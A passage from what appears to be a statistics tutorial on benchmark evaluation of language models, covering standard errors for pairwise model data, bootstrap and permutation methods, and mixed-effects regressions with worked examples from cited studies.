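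With ten models and both variances equal to 1, the variance of the mean over all 45 pairs is 4/10 + 1/45 = 0.42. Each pair value has variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so an analyst who treated the pairs as independent would get 3/45 = 0.07, and a standard error about 2.5 times too small.

| Models | Pairs | Variance of the average | Variance if pairs were independent | Standard error too small by | Independent pairs with the same information |
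|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.9 times | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 2.5 times | 7 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.21 | 0.016 | 3.6 times | 15 |
| 38 | 703 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 5.0 times | 28 |

With these variances, the design effect (the ratio between the two variance columns) is (2M − 1)/3, so treating the pairs as independent understates the variance by a larger factor as the number of models M grows.

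Measuring more pairs among the same models hardly helps, because it reduces only the second term. Suppose the team with ten models measures 20 of the 45 pairs, chosen so that each model is in four of them. The variance is 0.4 + 1/20 = 0.45, compared with 0.42 for all 45. With twelve models and 24 pairs, again four per model, the variance is 4/12 + 1/24 = 0.375, which is lower than with all 45 pairs among ten models.

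As with datasets, which variation counts as error depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the average similarity of these ten models, only the pair-level noise counts as error.

### Regressions with pairs as data points

Researchers usually want to explain a quantity measured on pairs, not just average it. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015) point out in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* that an ordinary regression on pairs understates the uncertainty of a slope when both the predictor and the noise are correlated across pairs that share a member.

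*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has regressions of this kind. The largest covers 349 models and uses all 60,726 pairs as samples. The outcome is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Sharing a base architecture raises this rate by 7.6 percentage points (standard error 0.1), and coming from the same company raises it by 6.6 points (standard error 0.3). Standard errors this small suggest that the regression treated the pairs as independent.

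With the equal variances assumed above, the standard error of an average over all pairs of 349 models would be about 15 times too small. Dividing the reported t-statistics by 15 would leave the architecture effect significant (from 102 to about 7) but not the company effect (from 21 to about 1.4). This is only a rough guide, because the standard error of a slope is usually understated by less than that of an average. The effects of the two models' sizes are more clearly in doubt. Each model has one size, so the data contain 349 sizes, not 60,726. The t-statistics for these effects are 2.6 and 3.0, so neither would be significant if the standard errors were just 1.6 times too small.

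### A cluster-robust standard error for pairs

For seeds within datasets, the simplest fix was to average within each dataset and test the averages. This doesn't carry over directly to pairs, because a pair belongs to two models while a seed belongs to only one dataset. Each pair's value would enter the averages of both its models, so those averages would not be independent.

Aronow and colleagues instead extend the clustered standard error, which Miller uses for questions about the same passage, to groups that overlap. For an average over P pairs, the steps are:

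1. Subtract the overall average from each pair value to get its residual.
2. For each model, add up the residuals of all its pairs and square the total.
3. Add the squared totals over all models, then subtract the sum of the squared residuals.
4. Divide by P². The square root is the standard error.

This is equivalent to adding up the products of residuals for every two pairs that share a model, plus the square of each residual. Step 3 subtracts the squared residuals once because each pair belongs to two models, so step 2 counts its squared residual twice. In a regression, the analyst first multiplies each residual by the predictor's value.

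The method assumes that the models are independent draws from a population, that pairs with no model in common are unrelated, and that there are many models. It does not require the two models' effects to be additive or normally distributed.

Clustering needs to account for the members of each pair, not just the pair. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) gives an example from international trade, where researchers sometimes cluster only on the pair of countries. This allows for correlation between Japan's exports to the United States and the United States' exports to Japan, but not between Japan's exports to the United States and its exports to Canada. A team that scores each pair of models on many prompts and clusters only by pair likewise ignores the correlation between pairs that share a model.

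Aronow and colleagues showed how much this can matter by reanalysing a well-known study of military disputes, with 39,988 yearly observations of 1,178 pairs of states. The study found that pairs with joint membership of international organisations had fewer disputes, with a coefficient of −0.011. The standard error was 0.002 with every observation treated as independent, 0.005 with clustering by pair, and 0.008 with clustering by state. The finding was no longer significant with clustering by state.

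The need for many models is a problem for most benchmark studies. In the example with ten models and both variances equal to 1, the formula gives an average variance of 0.26, but the true value is 0.42. Part of the shortfall arises because step 1 measures the residuals from the average of the same ten models, which hides some of what they have in common. Tabord-Meehan (2015), in *Inference with Dyadic Data*, simulated regressions in which every possible pair was present and units had effects of their own. The 95% intervals contained the true slope 63.7% of the time with 10 units, 86.2% with 25, 92.1% with 50 and 94.3% with 250. Taking the multiplier from a t-distribution instead of 1.96 raised the figure for 10 units only to 67.6%. Tabord-Meehan concludes that, with small-sample corrections, the method should work for most datasets with roughly 150 units.

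With few models the result of step 3 can even be negative, in which case there is no standard error at all.

### Resampling models

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and recomputing the result each time. For pair data, the thing to draw is the model. With ten models:

1. Draw ten models at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
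2. Form every pair among the ten draws. If A came up twice and B three times, the pair A–B enters six times.
3. Recompute the average, correlation or regression slope on these pairs.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing 45 pairs at random from the 45 would be wrong. It treats the pairs as independent, and would reproduce the variance of 0.07.

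If A is drawn twice, there is usually no value for the pair A–A. Snijders and Borgatti, who devised an early version of the method for social networks, fill the gap with a value chosen at random from the observed pairs. Other analysts leave the pair out. According to *Snowboot* (2019), which describes an R package that implements the Snijders–Borgatti version, the method is very popular in the social sciences but largely unknown in statistics.

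*Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) proves that drawing units in this way is valid as their number grows, for averages and for many more complicated statistics. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023), which studies systems that decide whether two items match, reports that the Snijders–Borgatti bootstrap for pair data has the right variance as the number of units grows, but the "subsets" and "two-level" bootstraps do not.

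Resampling needs no formula for the standard error, so it is convenient for statistics such as rank correlations. Like the cluster-robust method, it assumes that the models are independent draws from a population. The proof that resampling works applies to large numbers of models, so it gives no guarantee for six or ten.

### Permuting model labels

Sometimes the question is whether two pair quantities are related. Suppose one table contains the similarity of every two models' answers and another contains how often the two make the same mistake. A permutation test compares the observed correlation between the tables with the correlations that arise when the models' names are shuffled:

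1. Compute the correlation between the two tables across all pairs.
2. Shuffle the names of the models in one table, moving each model's row and column together.
3. Recompute the correlation, and repeat thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

Social scientists call this the quadratic assignment procedure. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains that the shuffle keeps the structure of the table intact and breaks only its relationship to the other table. A model that is unlike all the others remains so after the shuffle, but under a different name. Shuffling the 45 values individually would destroy that structure and again falsely assume that the values are independent.

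The test assumes that, if the tables are unrelated, every assignment of model names is equally likely. It works with few models, but six models have only 720 orderings, so p cannot be below about 0.001. It can't give a standard error for an average, because shuffling the names doesn't change the average. Aronow and colleagues also object that it doesn't provide valid confidence intervals.

The test is more complicated when the analyst wants to control for another variable, such as the models' accuracy. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, distinguish a strong null hypothesis, that the two tables are completely independent, from a weak one, that their relationship is zero once the other predictors are in the regression. Researchers almost always mean the weak one, but shuffling the similarity table also removes the relationship it has with accuracy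 in the real data.

One solution is to regress similarity on accuracy first and shuffle only the residuals. The analyst should also compare the slope divided by its standard error across shuffles, rather than the slope itself. Dekker and Krause cite a 2025 proof by Shi and Ding that, in linear regressions, no way of shuffling controls false positives for the weak hypothesis without a suitable version of this division. With few units, the cluster-robust variance is sometimes zero or negative, so Dekker and Krause drop those shuffles and report how many they dropped.

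### A random intercept for each member

The analyst can also fit the equation for x_ij directly as a regression, adding any predictors. Each model's effect is then a random intercept, a shift shared by all of that model's pairs and assumed to come from a normal distribution. The regression estimates σ_g² and σ_e² from the data and uses both to calculate the standard errors.

Geneticists use this method to study how landscapes separate animal populations, because genetic distance is a property of a pair of populations. *Genetic connectivity of wolverines in western North America* describes each pair's residual as the sum of two population effects and an observation error. *Developing approaches for linear mixed modeling in landscape genetics* expresses the same assumption as a covariance, which is a fixed fraction of the total variance for pairs that share a population and zero for other pairs.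 In the notation used here, that fraction is σ_g²/(2σ_g² + σ_e²), which can't exceed one half.

Each model needs a single intercept, whichever side of the pair it is on. If a table lists the pairs in two columns, "first model" and "second model", and the analyst gives each column its own set of intercepts, the regression treats model A in the first column and model A in the second as two unrelated models.

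Of the four methods, this one makes the strongest assumptions. It assumes that the two effects are additive and roughly normal, and that the regression has the right shape. When these assumptions held in simulations by Aronow and colleagues, its estimates were considerably more precise than those from an ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors. When they fitted a straight line to mildly curved data, its standard errors were substantially too small, while the cluster-robust ones remained correct. They also could not fit the model to the data on military disputes after days on a computing cluster, but fitting it to a few hundred pairs of models takes much less computation.

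### Thirty-eight models and 703 pairs

Tieman and Markou studied whether models that write differently also fail differently. They collected responses from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much better the responses compress together than apart, beyond what their length and mix of characters would predict. They then compared this measure with how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on each of ten benchmarks, corrected for chance, using rank correlations that controlled for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning.

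The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks and averaged −0.216, so pairs of models that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. Each model was in 37 of the 703 pairs. Model-level effects accounted for 58.6% of the variance in the ranks of the predictor and 61% to 85% in those of the outcome. The equal-variance assumption used above corresponds to 67%, so it is realistic.

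The 95% interval for each benchmark's correlation comes from resampling models 2,000 times. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation was −0.238 and the interval ran from −0.47 to −0.02. If the 703 pairs had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 0.07 to either side, making it about a third as wide. On WorldSense, the correlation was −0.171, which would be highly significant with 703 independent pairs, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.04. Only four of the ten intervals excluded zero.

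Two checks support the intervals. Estimating the uncertainty by leaving out one model at a time gave intervals of nearly the same width. Tieman and Markou also simulated 300 datasets with no true association and the same model-level shares of variance as the real data. The resampling interval excluded zero in 3.0% of them, compared with a nominal 5%, so it seems slightly cautious at this number of models.

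Resampling corrects the uncertainty but does not show whether the association comes from the pairs or from the individual models. A model with an odd style and odd mistakes could produce a correlation by itself, through its 37 pairs. To check this, Tieman and Markou estimated each model's effect on both quantities and subtracted it. When every pair is present, a model's effect is the average of its pairs minus the overall average, with the difference multiplied by (M − 1)/(M − 2). The remaining association was slightly stronger, at −0.257, and negative on nine of the ten benchmarks, so it does not come from differences between individual models.

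### When all pairs share the same datasets

Studies normally measure every pair on the same questions, which creates dependence even between pairs with no model in common. If one dataset has a tempting wrong answer to many of its questions, all pairs will share more errors on it. Suppose each of D datasets shifts all pairs by a random amount with variance σ_h². The variance of the overall average becomes

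4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/(number of pairs) + σ_h²/D.

With ten models, eight datasets and all three variances equal to 1, the last term adds 0.125, for a total of 0.55. Adding models or pairs doesn't reduce the last term.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The researchers computed each model's average error on each question, then correlated these errors across questions for each of the 105 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. The models thus tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. If their errors had been independent, averaging the 15 models would have shrunk the errors by a factor of √15 = 3.87, but averaging did not reduce the models' bias at all. Wrong answer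 keys could produce the same pattern, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys made little difference.

Tieman and Markou computed two kinds of interval. One comes from resampling models and shows how the result might change with other models on the same questions. The other, for the average over benchmarks, treats the ten benchmarks as the independent units and runs from −0.309 to −0.122. This second interval describes new benchmarks but the same 38 models. All ten estimates use those models and the same predictor, so a peculiarity of the models could shift all ten together. An interval for new models on new benchmarks would have to include both sources of variation, for example by drawing both models and benchmarks at random in each bootstrap round.

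### Models that are related to each other

All four methods treat each model as a separate draw, but many models are closely related. The 349 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* include many variants of the same few base models, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On another leaderboard, when two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

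Suppose the ten models in the earlier example are five pairs of near-copies, and the two models in each pair have the same effect. The first term of the variance is then 4/5 instead of 4/10, as if there were only five models. If models in the same family have similar but not identical effects, the first term is multiplied by the design effect, with families as the groups and the correlation between two family members' effects as the intraclass correlation.

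A team can account for this by resampling whole families in the bootstrap instead of single models, or by keeping one model from each family. Both options leave fewer independent units, and a study of ten models from three companies has too few families for either to work well.

Related models can also be hard to identify. Among the 15 small models, errors were not distinguishably more similar within families than across them. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Such relationships can link pairs with no model in common. If C learned from A's outputs, the pairs A–B and C–D are related, but a cluster-robust standard error treats them as independent. Aronow and colleagues warn that in these cases their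 standard errors will probably be too small, though still better than those that ignore shared members.

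## Random-intercept models and what they correct

Averaging the seeds within each dataset and running a t-test is a sound way to compare two models. But the six-model study has fifteen pairs, and each t-test estimates the noise from only eight numbers. A mixed-effects model analyses all 240 scores in one regression, so every comparison uses the same, more precise estimate of the noise. It also shows how much of the variation comes from the datasets and how much from the seeds. Leaving out a term the regression needs can make the standard errors too small or too large.

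### The equation

For the six-model study, the regression is

score = overall mean + model effect + dataset intercept + model-by-dataset intercept + seed noise.

- The overall mean is the average score across all models and datasets.
- The model effect is how far one of the six models lies above or below that mean. It is a fixed effect, so the regression estimates a separate value for each named model.
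- The dataset intercept is a random intercept. It raises or lowers all 30 scores on a dataset by the same amount, because some datasets are harder than others. The regression treats the eight shifts as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and estimates the variance of that distribution.
- The model-by-dataset intercept shifts the five scores in one cell. It is the interaction from the earlier calculation. There are 48 such shifts, with a variance of their own.
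- Seed noise is a separate draw for each of the 240 scores.

The assumed variances are the same as before: 100 for datasets, 4 for cells and 1 for seed noise.

Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe an R package for such regressions. In its notation the equation is

score ~ model + (1 | dataset) + (1 | dataset:model)

Each pair of brackets adds a random intercept for the groups named after the bar. The formula leaves out the overall mean and the noise because the model always includes them.

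The regression can separate the cell intercept from seed noise only because each cell has several seeds. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models perform across languages, has one score for each combination of seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. Its regression has random intercepts for pairs of factors, such as benchmark and model, but none for the three-way combination, because a repeatable effect can't be separated from run-to-run noise with a single score. The six-model study would have the same limitation with one seed per cell.

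The six models also share each seed's draw of training examples, so an analyst could add an intercept for each combination of dataset and seed. In a balanced table, the extra intercept doesn't change the standard error of a difference between models, because the effect of the shared draw cancels out.

### How the software estimates the variances

The software searches for the variances and model averages with the highest likelihood, meaning the values under which the observed scores would be most probable. lme4 shortens the search by varying only the ratio of each random effect's standard deviation to the noise standard deviation. The six-model study has two such ratios, with true values of 10 for datasets and 2 for cells. For each candidate pair of ratios, formulas give the best model averages and noise variance directly.

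Plain maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances. For example, the eight dataset-level gaps between A and B average 1.7 points, and their squared distances from that average add up to 56.6. Maximum likelihood divides this sum by eight and gets a variance of 7.1. But the 1.7 was calculated from the same eight gaps, so it lies closer to them than the true average does, which makes the sum of squares a little too small. Dividing by seven, as the t-test does, gives 8.1 and corrects for this on average.

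Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, extends this correction to regressions with any number of fixed effects. It integrates the likelihood over all possible values of the fixed effects, so the variance estimates account for uncertainty in those effects. Bates and colleagues show that REML changes the divisor for the noise variance from n to n − p, where p is the number of fixed effects. In the six-model study, maximum likelihood would understate the variance that determines the precision of model comparisons by one eighth.

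For a balanced table, REML normally gives the same answer as a calculation by hand:

1. Take the variance of the five seeds within each cell and average it over the 48 cells. This estimates seed noise, so it should be about 1.
2. From each cell's average, subtract the model's average and the dataset's average, and add back the overall average. The variance of what remains, with a divisor of 35, should be about 4 + 1/5 = 4.2, because averaging five seeds leaves a fifth of their noise. Subtracting that fifth gives the cell variance of 4.
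3. Take the variance of the eight dataset averages. It should be about 100 + 4/6 + 1/30 = 100.7, and subtracting the last two parts gives 100.

The standard error of a difference between two models comes from step 2. Each model's average contains noise from eight cells, so the standard error is √(2 × 4.2/8) = 1.02, which matches the correct value calculated earlier.

The subtraction in step 2 can give a negative number if the cells vary less than seed noise alone would predict. A variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of right-or-wrong answers in weakly related groups, the regression estimated both group variances as zero even though the data were grouped.

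Singular fits are common when there are few groups. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated ecological data with two to eight groups. When the fit was singular, a regression with the correct terms gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. For a balanced table, a t-test on the dataset averages avoids the problem because it uses their total spread without dividing it into cell variance and seed noise.

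### Reading the output

Suppose the variance estimates come out exactly as assumed, and the average scores are 78.0 for A, 76.3 for B, 75.5 for C, 74.9 for D, 74.5 for E and 73.2 for F. By default, R takes the first model as the reference and reports the others as differences from it:

| Fixed effect | Estimate | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A | 78.0 | 3.61 | 21.6 |
| B minus A | −1.7 | 1.02 | −1.66 |
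| C minus A | −2.5 | 1.02 | −2.44 |
| D minus A | −3.1 | 1.02 | −3.03 |
| E minus A | −3.5 | 1.02 | −3.42 |
| F minus A | −4.8 | 1.02 | −4.68 |

The standard error of A's average is much larger than the others because it includes the variation in difficulty between datasets, which cancels in the differences. The 21.6 in the first row comes from testing whether A's true average score is zero, so it has no practical use.

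The output also lists the three variances, which the analyst can use to compute intraclass correlations. Two scores from the same cell have the correlation of 0.99 calculated earlier. Scores from two different models on the same dataset share only the dataset intercept, so their correlation is 100/105 = 0.95, which is why pairing by dataset improves precision so much.

The last variance includes everything that the regression leaves out. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) studies how favourably language models write about brands. Its regression has random intercepts for the brand, the query language, the model provider and the prompt, but none for their combinations. The paper therefore warns against describing the leftover variance as pure repeat noise, since it would also include any unusual preference of one provider for one brand.

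### Testing whether the models differ

An omnibus test, such as the F-test, checks whether any of the six models differ. The F-test compares the variance of the six model averages, which is 2.70, with the variance that noise alone would produce if all the models were equally good, which is 4.2/8 = 0.525. This gives F = 2.70/0.525 = 5.1. With 5 degrees of freedom for the six averages and 5 × 7 = 35 for the noise estimate, the p-value is 0.001.

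In unbalanced data, the number of degrees of freedom for the noise is not obvious. lme4 prints t-values without p-values for this reason, and refers users to other packages. Satterthwaite's method, a common choice, sets

degrees of freedom = 2 × (squared standard error)² / variance of the squared standard error.

When the estimate of the standard error is less certain, the test has fewer degrees of freedom and requires a larger gap for significance. In the balanced six-model study, the formula gives 35 degrees of freedom. The Kenward–Roger method also enlarges the standard errors to allow for uncertainty in the variance estimates.

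The likelihood ratio test is an alternative to the F-test. The analyst fits the regression once with the model effects and once without them, and doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the models are equally good and there are many groups, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each parameter left out of the smaller regression. Both fits must use maximum likelihood, because REML likelihoods are not comparable between regressions with different fixed effects. For this balanced table the statistic equals 40 × ln(1 + F/7), which is 22.0. With five degrees of freedom, p is 0.0005, half the value from the F-test.

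With only eight datasets, the F-test is more reliable than the likelihood ratio test. The likelihood ratio test relies on an approximation for large numbers of groups, and in this design, at a nominal 5% level, it gives a false positive about 7% of the time. If only two of the models are compared, the rate is about 8%. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, found the same problem in simulated medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. When patients in a group resembled each other strongly, the likelihood ratio test gave too many false positives even with 40 groups of 50 patients. A t-test with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom did not, although it was too cautious when there were few groups, the groups were small, and patients within them were only weakly correlated.

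They also warn that software may by default count individual observations instead of groups when it calculates degrees of freedom. A comparison of two models in the six-model study would then have 80 − 2 = 78 degrees of freedom instead of 7, which would raise the false-positive rate to about 9% even with the correct standard error.

*Validity, Reliability, and Significance* (Riezler and Hagmann, 2021), a textbook on statistical methods for language processing, reports that other researchers have found no such inflation in the likelihood ratio test. The number of groups may explain much of the disagreement. A language-processing test set often has a thousand or more sentences, and if sentences are the groups, the two tests give nearly identical results.

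### Two models: the paired t-test again

With only A and B in the table, the regression reduces to the t-test on dataset averages. Let g be the average gap across the eight datasets, and s the standard deviation of the eight dataset-level gaps. The two model averages lie g/2 on either side of their midpoint, so their variance is g²/2. The squared standard error of the gap is s²/8, and half of it, s²/16, comes from each model. Therefore

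F = (g²/2) / (s²/16) = 8g²/s² = t².

The F-statistic is 8 × 1.7²/8.09 = 2.86, the square of the t-statistic, 1.69. With 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, the F-test gives the same p-value as the t-test, 0.13. The only exception to this equivalence is a singular fit. Mandujano Reyes shows the same equivalence for two models on a shared set of questions.

Including all six models in the regression changes the results slightly, because it estimates one noise level from all of them. The comparison of A and B then has a t-value of 1.66 with 35 degrees of freedom (p = 0.11). The gap between two models must be about 2.1 points to be significant, instead of 2.4.

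A random-intercept model assumes that the gap between two models varies equally across datasets for every pair. If A and B are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, the gap between them probably varies less than the gap between either of them and a less similar model, F. The shared standard error is then too large for A against B and too small for the less similar pairs. An analyst can check the assumption by computing the standard deviation of the eight dataset-level gaps for each pair.

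### When a term is missing

Fitting the six-model study with different random intercepts gives very different standard errors. The table shows each regression's average standard error under the assumed variances, and how often a nominal 5% test of A against B would give a false positive.

| Random intercepts | Estimated noise variance | Standard error of A minus B | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
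| None | 94.3 | 2.17 | under 0.01% |
| Dataset only | 4.1 | 0.45 | about 39% |
| Model-by-dataset only | 1.0 | 5.10 | practically none |
| Dataset and model-by-dataset | 1.0 | 1.02 | 5% |

Without random intercepts, differences in difficulty between datasets count as noise, and the test can hardly detect anything. A dataset intercept removes these differences, but they also cancel in a paired difference, so the standard error is close to the 0.50 of the pooled test on 40 differences. The interaction between model and dataset still counts as noise, and the regression averages it over 40 scores per model as if each score had its own interaction term, although the five seeds in a cell share one. Before any correction for fifteen tests, twelve of the fifteen pairs would be significant at the 0.05 level with this standard error, compared with six when the regression includes intercepts for both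 the dataset and the interaction.

A regression with only the model-by-dataset intercept counts eight cells per model, but it doesn't link A's and B's scores on the same dataset. It compares the models as if each had its own eight datasets, so it loses the benefit of pairing.

If a regression omits an effect that cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's score from another's, such as the difficulty of a dataset, the standard error is too large. The standard error is too small if the omitted effect doesn't cancel and several scores share it, as with the interaction. With one seed per cell, no two scores would share an interaction, so the dataset intercept alone would give the correct standard error of 1.12.

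Oberpriller and colleagues simulated the effect of temperature on plant height on different mountains. When the mountains differed only in average plant height, a regression that ignored them kept its 5% false-positive rate but was less likely to detect a real effect. When the effect of temperature itself differed between mountains, the same regression gave false positives 20% of the time, or 80% when those differences were larger. Temperature corresponds to the choice of model and the mountains to datasets, so these two cases match the first two rows of the table.

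The correct terms also depend on what the study compares. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tests whether the format of a prompt, such as the symbol that separates the answer options, changes the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. Its regression has one random intercept for each cell, which suits a comparison of formats because every format appears in every cell and the intercept cancels. But if a format helps some cells more than others, the regression treats that variation as independent noise. Representing it would require a random slope.

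### Six models on 1,497 questions

Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects, and their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The first version of the regression had a random intercept for subject but none for question, which Mandujano Reyes reported as an error. The error was harmless in that it made the standard error too large. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157 (1.57 percentage points) in that version. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test.

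The subject intercept has little effect on comparisons between models because every model answers questions from every subject. Differences in question difficulty were a larger source of shared variation, which the first version, without a question intercept, treated as noise. Adding that intercept reduced the squared standard error by 31%, which implies that questions account for about 31% of the variance within a subject.

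The omnibus test lost power in the same way. An analysis of variance that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave F = 2.90 (p = 0.013), while one that included the questions gave F = 4.45 (p = 0.0005).

The pairwise results depend on the procedure. In the paired tests, five of the fifteen pairs were significant before correction for multiple comparisons and three after it. Only two of those three were also significant in the mixed-effects model. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, had p = 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. Both procedures are defensible, and the evidence for that pair is about the same under either. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would hide this.

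The regression has no separate intercept for each combination of model and subject. If Mistral's advantage over Yi is large in law and absent in chemistry, the standard error doesn't account for that variation. The results therefore apply to further questions from these 14 subjects but are weaker evidence about new subjects.

### Comparing methods across seeds and hyperparameters

Riezler and Hagmann's textbook shows how much a question or sentence intercept can matter. They compared three translation systems: a baseline, a version fine-tuned on sentences with human error markings, and a version fine-tuned on human-corrected sentences. With one baseline and three training seeds for each fine-tuned version, there were seven translations of each of the 1,041 test sentences. Averaging over the seeds and ignoring which sentence a score came from gave p = 0.517 for a difference between the systems.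 Using all seven translations and adding a sentence intercept reduced the leftover variation from 0.258 to 0.059, and p fell below 0.0001.

Most of that gain is legitimate, because the difficulty of a sentence cancels between systems. But the regression has no separate intercept for each training run. If one run was lucky, it translated all 1,041 sentences a little better, and the test counts this luck as 1,041 separate pieces of evidence. The tiny p-value supports a claim that these trained systems differ on new sentences, but for a claim about the training methods, the independent units are three runs of each fine-tuned version and a single baseline.

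In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) turned this approach into a general way to test whether a new machine-learning method beats a baseline across seeds and hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They credit Robertson and Kanoulas with proposing in 2012 to treat test data as random effects.

Their main example is R3F, a method for fine-tuning the language model BART that held the best published results on two summarisation benchmarks. R3F was meant to make fine-tuning less sensitive to hyperparameters. On news articles, the researchers first compared the best version of each method. R3F scored 44.72 and the baseline 44.15 on Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

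They then included every configuration listed in the original R3F paper: three values of the regularisation strength λ, two types of random noise and five seeds, 30 combinations in all. R3F averaged 41.06 over these, while the baseline still averaged 44.15 over its 18 seeds. The baseline now scored higher, again with p below 0.0001.

To find the cause, they fitted a second regression to the R3F scores alone, with a random intercept for each source of variation. For Rouge-1 the shares of the variance were:

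| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which article the model summarised | 55.8% |
| λ | 15.0% |
| Seed | 0.7% |
| Type of noise | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 27.1% |

Across the three versions of Rouge, λ accounted for 8% to 28% of the variance, more than any other setting. The seed accounted for less than 1% in all three. The largest λ, 0.1, performed worst. Hagmann and colleagues conclude that whether R3F wins depends on finding the right λ.

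They use the first share, 55.8%, as a reliability coefficient. This is an intraclass correlation, the correlation between two scores on the same article from different configurations. They call values between 50% and 75% moderate and lower values poor. The coefficient describes how consistently a method scores individual articles. It would also rise if the articles varied more in difficulty, so it doesn't show how precisely the study compares two methods.

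The second significance test has a gap similar to the one in the translation example, because its regression has an intercept for each article but none for each λ. The variance attributed to λ corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.0 points. If the three values were a random sample of possible settings, λ alone would give R3F's average a standard error of 5.0/√3 = 2.9 points, and the 3.1-point loss to the baseline would be only about one standard error. The three values were chosen deliberately, so the result is better read as describing this particular grid. R3F lost on average over the grid but won slightly at its best setting, and the second result matters more to a user who can tune λ.

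### Biomedical models on thirteen datasets

Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2025), in *Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models*, applied a mixed-effects model to BLURB, a benchmark of biomedical language tasks. They used 5,154 fine-tuned copies of four models on 13 datasets, varying the seed, learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs. Their regression has random intercepts for the model, the dataset and their combination, along with effects for the training settings.

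The estimated variance was 70.9 between datasets, 19.8 between cells (model–dataset pairs) and 9.8 between models. Scores therefore depended more on how well a model suited a particular dataset than on the model's general quality. BioLinkBERT, for instance, had a cell intercept of 9.6 points on one dataset and −0.4 on another.

On the public leaderboard, BioLinkBERT led Microsoft's BiomedBERT by 2.23 points. The regression estimated the lead at 0.33 points, and Sanchez Carmona and colleagues conclude that the difference is seven times smaller than previously reported. But the standard error of that estimate is 1.38, so its 95% interval extends from about −2.4 to 3.0, which includes both zero and the leaderboard's 2.23. The two figures may also measure different things, because the regression averages over many training settings, while leaderboard entries usually come from tuned ones.

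The large standard error is not surprising. With a cell variance of 19.8 and 13 datasets, the difference between two models has a standard error of at least √(2 × 19.8/13) = 1.75 when the claim is about datasets of this kind. Adding more runs to the study's 99 or so per cell would not reduce this figure. The study's own standard error is somewhat smaller because it comes from a regression with different terms.

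They also treat the four models as random draws rather than fixed effects. This lets the regression estimate the variance between models, though from only four values, and it pulls each model's estimated average towards the overall average. They acknowledge that the method is better suited to comparing many models.

### Datasets nested within papers

Random intercepts can also represent groups that come from the literature instead of an experiment. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared neural networks with generalised additive models, a more interpretable type of model, on 430 datasets in total. For each dataset they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two methods' errors, so each outcome is a paired comparison and the difficulty of the dataset largely cancels.

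The effect of the paper doesn't cancel. Its authors may have tuned one method more carefully or prepared the data in a way that suited it, which would bias all their comparisons in the same direction. Doohan and colleagues therefore gave each paper a random intercept, with fixed effects for year, research area, dataset size, number of predictors and network complexity. They fitted separate regressions for three measures of error and found no consistent advantage for either method.

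The intraclass correlations were 0.76 for root mean squared error, 0.78 for R² and 0.97 for AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. Results from the same paper were therefore very similar, even after allowing for the characteristics of the datasets. The AUC analysis had 111 datasets from 37 papers, an average of three per paper. If every paper had three, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.97 = 2.94, and the 111 datasets would carry as much information about the average difference as 38 independent ones. For root mean squared error, the 227 datasets from 78 papers would be equivalent to about 93 independent ones.

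## Choosing the random effects and the population a claim covers

The random intercepts in the six-model study treat its eight datasets as draws from a larger population. If the team cared only about those eight, the standard error of the gap between A and B would fall from 1.02 points to 0.22. The team can't tell from the scores which figure is right, because that depends on what it wants to claim, so it has to settle the claim before choosing the regression terms.

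### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

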